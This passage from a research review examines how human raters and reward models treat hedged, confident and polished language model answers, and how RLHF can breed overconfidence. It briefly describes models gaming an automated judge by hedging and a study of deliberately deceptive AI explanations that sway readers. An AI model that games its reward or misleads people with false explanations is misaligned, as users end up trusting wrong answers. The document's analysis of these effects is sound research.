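Nobody varied the wording while keeping the content the same, so hedged texts may have lost because they were worse. Zhou and colleagues' own tests of nine chatbots show how much this could matter. On multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with weakeners. Suppose a rater compares one answer of each kind, always recognises a right answer, ignores tone, and tosses a coin when both are right or both are wrong. She would choose the strengthened answer about 60% of the time:

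$$0.53 \times 0.68 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.53 \times 0.68 - 0.47 \times 0.32) \approx 0.605$$

That is a bigger margin than the 8% in the preference data, even though this rater has no bias. Preference data contain few exam questions, so the calculation shows only that differences in quality could explain the whole result.

The counts also depend on pattern matching. Zhou and colleagues compiled 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners from the chatbots' exam answers, and revised the patterns until they were over 90% accurate on those answers. They warn that other researchers may need to adapt the patterns to other kinds of text, and conversations and summaries differ a lot from exam answers. Some common weakeners, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", may mark a refusal to answer, which raters have good reason to reject. Others can appear in sentences that express no doubt, such as "it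 is possible to freeze the dough".

A search for "I think" would label the more confident answer as the unsure one in an example from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read pairs of answers. A user wanted flavorings for beef patties. The chosen answer began "I think you'll find it interesting", which expresses no doubt. The rejected one began "Hm, I wonder if you're looking for", which does sound unsure.

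Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues treat all four datasets as human judgments, though one may not be. The summaries are, since *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback datasets, lists them as explicit rankings collected through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. But the name Synthetic Instruct suggests that software produced at least part of that dataset, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain how anyone decided which of its texts were better. If its builders simply labeled a stronger model's answers as better than a weaker model's, the weaker model's habits would look like things people dislike. The published percentages combine all four datasets, so they can't show whether the result holds without Synthetic Instruct. All four also date from 2023 or earlier, and raters may react differently to hedges from better models.

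### From a slight preference to a steep penalty

The preference against hedges was slight in the data but very strong in the reward model that OpenAssistant trained on that data. Zhou and colleagues gave this model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". They tested 183 pairs of questions and openings, using 30 common phrases. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

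If these scores follow the formula in the first section, the reward model predicts that raters would choose a plain opening over a weakened one 99.7% of the time, and a strengthened one over a weakened one 94% of the time. In the data, plain texts beat weakened ones at most 55% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because a reply that stops before the answer is unlike most text the model learned from. The model also penalised any comment on certainty, not just expressions of doubt. Scores fell 3.2 points from plain to strengthened openings, and another 2.7 from strengthened to weakened ones.

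Reward models can also learn to prefer hedged answers. In an experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answers were more hedged. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in the number of hedge words between two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer, so the model could have learned from their length as well as their hedging. Still, the result suggests that reward models have no inherent bias against hedges.

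Zhou and colleagues also looked for the effect in language models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers both used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same change from the base to the chat versions. The chat versions went through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, and the GPT-3 versions may differ in other ways.

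The prompts may explain why RLHF would increase strengtheners if raters don't prefer them. Of the 49 prompts, 40 asked for an expression of certainty or doubt, so a plain answer would not have followed the instructions. A model that had learned to avoid weakeners would have to use strengtheners instead. When Zhou and colleagues asked the question without that instruction, only 5% of answers contained a marker of either kind. In ordinary use, then, a penalty on doubt would mostly lead to plain statements, including wrong ones.

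### Do newer reward models do the same?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores, such as "Confidence: 9", to existing answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) to the one with a low score (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. Because every copy had either a high or a low score, this test can't show whether the models rewarded high confidence or penalized low confidence.

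The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with RLHF and measured its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. When the model answered without reasoning first, the error grew on only two of six question sets if the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, and on five if some of them did. So RLHF made the model more overconfident mainly when the reward model was scoring its statements of confidence.

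One of their corrections removes the confidence score *s* from an answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares that reward with a running average of earlier ones:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the reward without the confidence score, *r̄* is the running average, and *s* is the confidence score, from 0 to 1. Stating high confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average, and stating low confidence raises it for one that scores below average. If *r̂* is 1 and *r̄* is 0.5, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.4 and stating 10% lowers it to 0.6. On a set of common-sense questions, ordinary RLHF gave a calibration error of 17 points and accuracy of about 76%, while the corrected version gave 5 points and about 77%. The correction still relies on the reward model to tell good answers from bad ones, so stating high confidence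 would also raise the reward for a polished wrong answer that the model scored highly.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how reward models score verbal hedges. They used OpenAssistant's reward model and four newer ones, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. For questions with known answers, they compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, except that one model did the opposite on one of the four question sets.

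Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a direct wrong answer, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for OpenAssistant's model, which was often close to guessing anyway, to 30.6 points for one of the newer models.

These tests compared hedged answers with plain ones and left out strengtheners, so they show that the models penalize doubt but not whether the models also reward added confidence. They also don't show that human raters caused the penalty. People and AI systems together curated the training data for three of the newer models, which come from the company Skywork.

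### Correcting the penalty

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and computes the score from it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

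This requires no retraining. The table shows the effect on the RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Llama-8B, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

| How often the reward model preferred | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a hedged right answer to a direct wrong one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| a direct right answer to a hedged right one, on questions it got right | 99.7% | 65.4% |
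| a direct right answer to a hedged right one, on questions it got wrong | 98.6% | 33.7% |

The last two rows are the most encouraging. Before the correction, the model almost always preferred direct wording. Afterwards, it tended to prefer direct wording when it could identify the right answer and hedged wording when it couldn't. Across the five models, the average loss from hedging a right answer shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points (a negative loss means hedging helped slightly). Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

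The correction worked less well on confidence labels. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and noted which version a reward model preferred. They then measured the correlation between the preferred label and whether the model had picked out the right answer itself. For one Skywork model, a full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which started with the highest correlation, a full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength correction left it unchanged. Some of that model's preferences about confidence had evidently been informative, and the full correction removed them too.

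Fein and colleagues mostly tested questions with checkable answers. They didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so it remains untested whether the correction would make a chatbot admit doubt more often or at the right moments.

### Is it a mistake to mark down a hedge?

A rater who prefers the more direct of two correct answers has not misjudged them. If someone asks for an oven temperature, "180 degrees" is more useful than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's 180 degrees". Fein and colleagues allow for this by ranking a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Penalising hedges is a mistake only when it puts a direct wrong answer above a hedged answer.

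A rater who can't check the answers may also be making a reasonable guess by choosing the unhedged one, because hedged answers were wrong more often in the *Wrong with Confidence* tests.

Hedging can also be a way to avoid being caught in an error. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models with an automated judge that compares claims. A model could game the judge by hedging systematically, so the method multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with caption length.

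The stronger objection to penalising hedges concerns training. A rater who marks down a hedge wants an answer from someone who knows, but a model can escape the penalty by leaving out the hedge and knowing no more than before. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right and raters take off *h* points for any hedge. Raters notice a wrong answer with probability *q*, and when they do, they take off *d* fewer points if it was hedged. Hedging then pays only if

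$$(1 - p)\,q\,d > h$$

Hosking and colleagues' raters caught at most 21% of the wrong baseline answers, so *q* might be about 0.2. If an answer is as likely to be wrong as right, hedging would then help the model only if *d* were more than ten times *h*. Few raters are likely to be that lenient about a hedged mistake, so the model does better by never hedging, even though each rater's preference was reasonable when she expressed it.

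Training against hedges doesn't guarantee clear answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models favour vague statements considerably more than people do, so a model could learn to replace "I'm not sure" with something too vague to be wrong. Readers would find it harder to recognise that as doubt.

Hedges help most when they are on contributions that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people working with an AI system accepted 59% of its wrong contributions. When the researchers added hedges to exactly those contributions, people accepted 34% of them, and they accepted the correct ones about as often as before. When the system decided where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct contributions, and the hedges didn't significantly help people tell right from wrong. Raters have reason to be unimpressed by hedges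 placed this way.

Instructions could ask raters to judge whether a hedge is warranted. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) prompts an automated judge to score honesty separately from instruction-following, based on whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. An answer scores well if it is right and confident, or if it says precisely what it is unsure about. Human raters could use the same standard, but only for answers whose correctness they can check.

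## Does polished writing itself hide errors?

Polish is harder to study than tone because it varies less between answers. One model may hedge where another doesn't, but current models nearly always write grammatical, well-organised prose, whether or not what they say is true. Readers also tend to find that prose easy to read. In an experiment from *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and found the model's text easier to read about 70% of the time.

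When two answers are about equally polished, polish can't explain why a rater picks one of them, because it raises both scores. It could still do harm when raters judge answers one at a time. If polish makes every answer seem more reliable, raters will let more errors through in all of them. Comparing polished answers with each other won't reveal this, so testing for it requires showing raters the same claims in worse prose.

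### Fabrications written as well as the truth

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether readers can tell true text from false when both are equally polished. They prepared a true and a fabricated academic summary on each of three subjects: silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The fabrications matched the true summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. One placed the origin of silk production under an emperor of the fictional "Hua Dynasty", and another included an invented molecule, "Theanine-B".

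The researchers recruited 81 people through Prolific and excluded anyone who claimed expertise in the subjects. Each participant read three summaries, one per subject, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Participants saw each of their three summaries in a different display. One showed only the text. Another added a "Made with AI" banner, which appeared on true and fabricated summaries alike. The third added a sidebar that named sources and gave the number of verified claims, such as "5/5".

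| Display | Average rating of fabricated text | Average rating of true text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

With no signal, participants rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true text, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .43). Some participants said they had relied on the prose, including one who judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

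In Zhang and colleagues' study, true text averaged 6.70 with a "Made with AI" label and 5.78 without it, while fabrications were rated lower with the label. These averages don't support their claim that the label makes people discount accurate text as well as false text.

The sidebar produced by far the largest gap, but the researchers set it by hand to show verified claims for every true summary and none for the fabricated ones, which practically gave participants the answer. A working version would have to split a text into claims, search the web for each, weigh the sources, and lower the score when the model's repeated answers contradicted one another. The researchers built such a system and ran it on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. It would score a correct answer above a wrong one about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that many web pages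 also support popular misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the 4.15-point gap as an upper bound on the display's effect.

### Could readers really not tell?

The result for text alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Each participant gave only one rating per display, so different people rated the true and fabricated texts shown without a signal. The topics also differed. Without a signal, the only true text was about quantum computing, and the fabrications were about silk and matcha. With the label, the quantum text was fabricated, and the silk and matcha texts were true.

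The quantum text received the lower average both times, when it was true and when it was false. Perhaps people simply find claims about quantum computing harder to believe. Suppose that being true adds *t* points to a text's rating and being about quantum computing takes away *q* points, whatever the display. The two gaps then give

$$t - q = -0.50, \qquad t + q = 1.66$$

so *t* is 0.58 and *q* is 1.08. On these assumptions, readers could tell true from false a little, and the choice of subjects hid it. The assumptions are generous, since they treat the three groups of participants as alike and the label as affecting every text equally. But the statistics leave room for this too. If each group had 27 people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap without a signal runs from about −1.6 to +0.6.

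Even a perfectly balanced version of the experiment could not show that polish caused the mistakes, because every text in it was well written. A participant who knows nothing about Chinese dynasties would probably miss the false emperor in badly written prose too. The experiment shows only that readers without specialist knowledge had trouble telling the texts apart.

To find out whether polish hides errors, researchers would need four versions of each answer: true and polished, true and clumsy, false and polished, false and clumsy. They could then calculate raters' sensitivity for each kind of prose:

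$$d' = z(\text{share of true answers passed}) - z(\text{share of false answers passed})$$

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In an invented example, raters pass 84% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones when the prose is polished, and 69% and 40% when it is clumsy. Sensitivity is about 0.75 in both cases, so raters are equally good at telling true from false. Only their criterion has shifted, so they pass 50% more false answers when the prose is polished, but also more true ones. If polish made errors harder to notice, sensitivity would be lower for the polished answers.

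### Bad grammar against false facts

An earlier experiment, in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (2023), did include clumsy text. (A different paper, from 2026, on automated reviewers has a similar title.) Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had the facts right but contained the kind of spelling or grammar mistakes an English learner might make. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and edited any that lacked the intended errors.

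Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then made 5,280 comparisons between two answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Twenty "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, made 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every player starts at the same rating, here 1000. The expected score of answer A against answer B, counting a tie as half a win, is

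$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Type of answer, about 100 words long | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Facts right, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Facts right, grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer answers with factual errors to answers with grammar mistakes. Crowdworkers rated answers with major factual errors and answers with bad grammar only 10 points apart, an expected score of 51%. Experts clearly preferred bad grammar to major factual errors, with an expected score of 78%. They rated an answer with one minor factual error slightly above the ungrammatical one, which is reasonable if the error is a wrong name. GPT-4, used as an automated judge, showed the preference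 that Wu and Aji describe more strongly, rating several major factual errors at 861 and bad grammar at 771.

The major errors were obvious. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Based on the crowdworkers' ratings, a correct answer would still have an expected score of only 59% against one with major errors. Crowdworkers also rated answers with major errors above correct answers half as long (1025 against 970), while experts rated the correct ones higher.

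In a second round, people rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Even on language, the correct answer had an expected score of only 56% against the ungrammatical one among crowdworkers. The mistakes were hard to miss, as one ungrammatical answer began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation". If crowdworkers barely responded to bad grammar, the experiment couldn't reveal much about how it affects their judgment of facts. The accuracy ratings give a faint hint of an effect, since crowdworkers rated answers with several minor factual errors at 1036 and answers with bad grammar but correct facts at 1015. That gap amounts to an expected score of 53% for the answers with factual errors, which might be noise.

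The clumsy answers were also new answers that gave different advice from the polished ones, so the content was not held constant. Wu and Aji included no answer that was both clumsy and false. The ratings therefore show how much each fault lowers an answer's score, but not whether raters notice a false claim more readily when the prose around it is bad.

### Bold type in a French voting arena

Formatting varies far more than grammar between current models, so it is easier to relate to people's choices. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The main analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. It extends the formula that engineers use for reward models:

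$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f)}}$$

Each model has a general strength *β*. Δ is the difference between the two answers in some feature *f*, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. *γ* is how strongly that difference is associated with winning.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. After also controlling for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in odds fell to 11%, or a chance of about 53%. Bold text, headings, lists and length tend to occur together, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects.

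Readability scores had almost no relation to which text won. A score one standard deviation higher on the French readability formula went with 0.8% lower odds of winning, which was not significant, and the effects of the other readability measures were also small and hard to interpret. This is the largest set of human choices discussed here that bears on whether people favour easy text, and it doesn't support the idea that they do. But readability formulas are crude calculations from features such as sentence and word length, and they don't measure how easy a text felt to the person who voted.

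We also can't tell from the votes whether formatting misled anyone, because the website doesn't record which answers were correct, and a well-placed heading may be a real improvement. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by removing the estimated effect of formatting from the ranking of models. If formatting mainly distracted voters, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests of ability that involve no voting. The correction didn't improve agreement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. Across 38 models with a score on the index, the rank correlation was 0.717 before the correction and 0.703 after, a difference within the margin of error.

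Bold text was also associated with a much larger advantage when people voted after a single request (30%) than after a longer conversation (7%). Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what each model can do. But voters chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment that varies the presentation of identical content could settle whether formatting sways votes.

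*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) tested whether page layout affects how people judge a text. About 600 people read excerpts laid out like a ChatGPT reply, like a Wikipedia article or as plain text, and their ratings of competence, trustworthiness, clarity and engagement hardly differed between the layouts. The look of a familiar source therefore had little effect by itself, but the participants weren't looking for errors, and page layout is different from bold type and headings inside an answer. No experiment seems to have added or removed those features in otherwise identical answers and counted the errors that raters missed.

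### The same words, easier to read

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, varied how easy model text was to read by changing how it appeared on the screen, while keeping the words the same. Their 297 participants imagined they were writers using an AI tool and watched it continue a story or a business text. The continuation appeared slowly, at a medium speed of 600 words a minute, almost instantly, from the last character backwards, or with its characters in random order. The researchers randomised which text came with which display.

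Participants in a study by Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman found the medium speed the most comfortable to read and also gave it the highest ratings for text quality. After controlling for the type of writing, the display accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort but only 2% of the variation in rated quality. The researchers had predicted no effect on quality. The study is a small version, on model text, of what psychologists did with coloured ink, but the participants judged quality instead of truth, and the texts contained no planted errors. Some participants also read meaning into the speed. Slow text was less comfortable to read than medium, but one participant said it gave the illusion that the computer was using more power and so would be more accurate.

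Editing a text alters more than its display, but it is closer to what polish usually means. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rewrite the abstracts of 150 machine learning papers. They asked 69 readers with training in the field to judge original, rewritten and fully machine-written abstracts, and didn't tell half of them which was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, this half rated the rewritten abstracts higher than the originals for clarity (0.82 versus 0.63) but lower for trust (0.28 versus 0.38). With only about 33 judgments of each kind of abstract, gaps of this size could easily be chance, but they give no sign that clearer prose earned more trust. The originals came from published researchers and may have left little room for improvement. The model also had to keep to 150 to 200 words, so it may have dropped information that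 readers wanted.

A much longer chain of rewriting did raise trust. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a study in which scientific texts were passed from one AI system to another about a hundred times. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. But the hedged claims had become more assertive during the rewriting, so at least part of the gain may come from tone. The passages that began assertive may also have changed in ways other than polish.

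### Did anyone measure how easy the text felt?

A test of processing fluency has to measure how easy the text felt to read. None of the rater studies discussed so far did this. Zhang and colleagues used "fluency" to mean the quality of the writing and did not ask participants how easy it was to read. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before answering, but that doesn't measure how long they took to read. Hosking and colleagues asked only how complex the answers were. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest recording how long voters spend on each answer, but the website's data don't include this.

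The closest studies measured ease alongside a judgment other than whether the text contained errors. The people who found model text easier to read in about 70% of pairs were guessing which text a person had written, and they tended to pick the easier one. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) compared a clear video with a less clear version. Ratings of processing fluency fell from 86.7 to 57.2 for the less clear version, and ratings of the message's credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7, as the fluency account predicts. But 126 people thought that someone had digitally altered the unclear video, compared with 22 for the clear one, and people who suspected tampering found the message less credible. The lower credibility may therefore come from suspicion instead of difficulty.

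Text has the same ambiguity. Clumsy prose is harder to read, but it also suggests a careless or poorly educated writer, and a rater might distrust it for that reason even if she found it easy to read. Zhang and colleagues describe this second route. Before language models, articulate prose usually took education and editing, so readers had some reason to treat it as a sign of competence. A rater who still does so is relying on an outdated cue, as is a reader who trusts a confident tone from a model that always sounds confident.

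The experiment proposed earlier for complex wording would ask raters how easy an answer felt and how expert its writer seemed. It could separate the two routes if it used the four versions of each answer. Raters should judge accuracy before they answer either question, because a question about ease might prompt them to discount it, as Oppenheimer's readers did with the faint print. Timing raters can't replace asking them about ease, because people may not feel a small difference in reading speed.

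## Do findings about chatbot users carry over to raters?

Much of the evidence that people trust confident model text comes from experiments on chatbot users. Users want an answer and have to decide whether to act on it, while raters judge answers they usually have no use for themselves. The user experiments are a good guide to how people interpret hedges, confident wording and explanations, because users and raters read the same kind of text, but they are a poorer guide to how many errors a rater will miss.

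### A game about capital cities

Zhou and colleagues, who searched the preference datasets, also had people on Prolific play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for the capitals that players of Sporcle, a trivia site, find hardest, so participants had to rely mostly on Marvin's wording. In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "Perhaps it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on replies with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, relied on plain statements about as often, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Marvin never named a city, so the experiment shows how people interpret the wording but not whether they would accept a false claim.

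Three further experiments, each with 25 new people, are closer to ordinary use. Participants saw Marvin's whole answer, chose whether to rely on it, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. Over 50 rounds, they gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of the answers were wrong, so the only way to finish ahead was to use the wording to decide when to rely on Marvin. Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which will have raised the average scores.

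| Marvin's wording | Good choices, first 20 rounds | Good choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sure when right, unsure when wrong | 97% over all 50 rounds | 97% over all 50 rounds |
| The same, but sure of five wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| The same, but unsure of five right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

When the wording always matched the truth, people relied on 94% of strengtheners and 7% of weakeners in the early rounds, and on 99% and nearly 1% after about 20 rounds. People who had seen five hedged right answers recovered completely once the wording became accurate, but people who had seen five confident errors did not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that users struggle to correct their impression of an overconfident model.

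Participants in the overconfident game had good reason to rely on confident answers, though. In the first 20 rounds, 66% of the answers with strengtheners were right, so relying on one gained 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up gained nothing. Someone who followed the wording every time would have chosen well in 75% of those rounds, and the participants did so in 76%. But they also relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers, because nothing distinguished them from the confident right ones.

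Most of the lasting harm seems to have come from lost trust. These participants relied on 9% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong. If they did so at the same rate in the later rounds, and half the answers in those rounds were hedged, this accounts for only about a third of their later mistakes. The rest must have come from looking up confident answers that were right. So feedback taught them to doubt a confident tone, and they kept doubting it after it became reliable.

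### Hedges in other languages and in the first person

Reliance on confident wording varies across languages and groups of people. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and showed each person 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language. Participants relied on strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the nearly 90% that Zhou and colleagues found with almost the same task.

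Japanese speakers were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in Japanese, so a hedge there may say less about doubt. Rathi and colleagues estimated how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and trusted:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{user relies on a strengthener}) \times P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid \text{strengthener})$$

For GPT-4o, this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5%, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. If raters read Japanese hedges the way chatbot users do, they might penalise them less than English hedges, but this is untested.

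The phrasing of a hedge matters too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Depending on the participant, the engine's answers had first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…"), impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") or no hedges. First-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

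The hedges appeared at random, so users couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. If the system was right at least half the time, people must have got more questions right by thinking harder or checking more when they saw a hedge. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models gave lower scores to first-person hedges, so training may discourage the wording that helped these users most.

Marking uncertainty in an AI's answer can also make people rely on it more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on displays that mark uncertainty at different levels of detail. When the display marked individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors. When it marked relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI. This may be because marking some parts of an answer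 as doubtful makes the unmarked parts look checked, much as people treat a plain statement as a confident one.

### Longer answers, reasons and false reasons

The user experiment closest to rating is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In it, 301 people on Prolific each read 40 model answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and 50% to 63% of them were right. The researchers scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0.5, and one who always can scores 1.

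With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the models' text didn't convey. The human scores roughly predict that a rater who compared a right answer with a wrong one, and chose whichever seemed more likely to be correct, would choose the right one about 59% of the time. This forecast may be too low, because the AUC compares answers to different questions. Two answers to the same question can contradict each other, which warns the rater that one of them is wrong.

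In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw responses that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or similar wording. A long explanation, a short one or none followed, giving median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5. Surer wording and longer explanations both raised people's estimates. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable with an effect of length as without one.

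Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for answers with none, and the evidence favoured no difference. In signal detection terms, length shifted the criterion but left sensitivity about the same. Hosking and colleagues' raters also gave longer answers higher quality scores, so users and raters may well share this response to length.

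Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, for example when a model that was internally unsure had said "I am not sure". In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. However, participants who also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves got no more of them right, probably because they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. A rater doesn't need to know the right answer to mark down a doubtful one, so well-placed hedges could help raters more than users, provided that raters don't penalise hedging itself.

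Giving reasons also makes people more trusting. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Adding an explanation made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Adding links to sources raised agreement with right answers, though less than explanations did, and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

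People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so this result may depend on those three texts.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested deliberately false explanations. Their 1,199 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were false. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict alone lowered belief by an estimated 1.72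 points, and a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The title's claim, that false explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and they measured persuasion by how far people moved their ratings. Honest feedback often agrees with what a person already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to move. Some of the materials are also doubtful. One published trivia example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The headline results don't depend on that item.

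Danry and colleagues also found that people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a false explanation, so a rater's own sense of expertise may not protect her much. False explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support their verdict. A rater who asks whether the reasons support the conclusion can catch some errors without looking anything up.

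### What changes when the reader is a rater?

None of these experiments gave the same answers to users and to raters, so any account of what the differences do is an inference.

Rating instructions ask raters to look for errors, while chatbot users mostly just want an answer, so a confident tone should influence raters less. Park and colleagues' participants were looking for errors, and tone affected them much less than it affected the players of the first capital-city game. But those players had only the wording to judge by, while Park and colleagues' participants had the whole argument, so the instruction to look for errors may explain little of the difference. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were also judging correctness, and more confident wording still raised their estimates.

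Looking things up should weaken the effect, but only for raters who do it. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants accepted it in nine of those. They were about as confident in these wrong answers as in the correct ones they accepted (6.2 and 6.0 out of 7).

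The participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up requests, such as asking for sources. Over both rounds, they answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In four other cases, they checked sources and still accepted the wrong answer. With 16 people, these counts are only suggestive, but they are consistent with the larger experiment, in which links made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

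A confident tone may also make raters less likely to check, as it did for people in Sah and colleagues' study of weight estimates.

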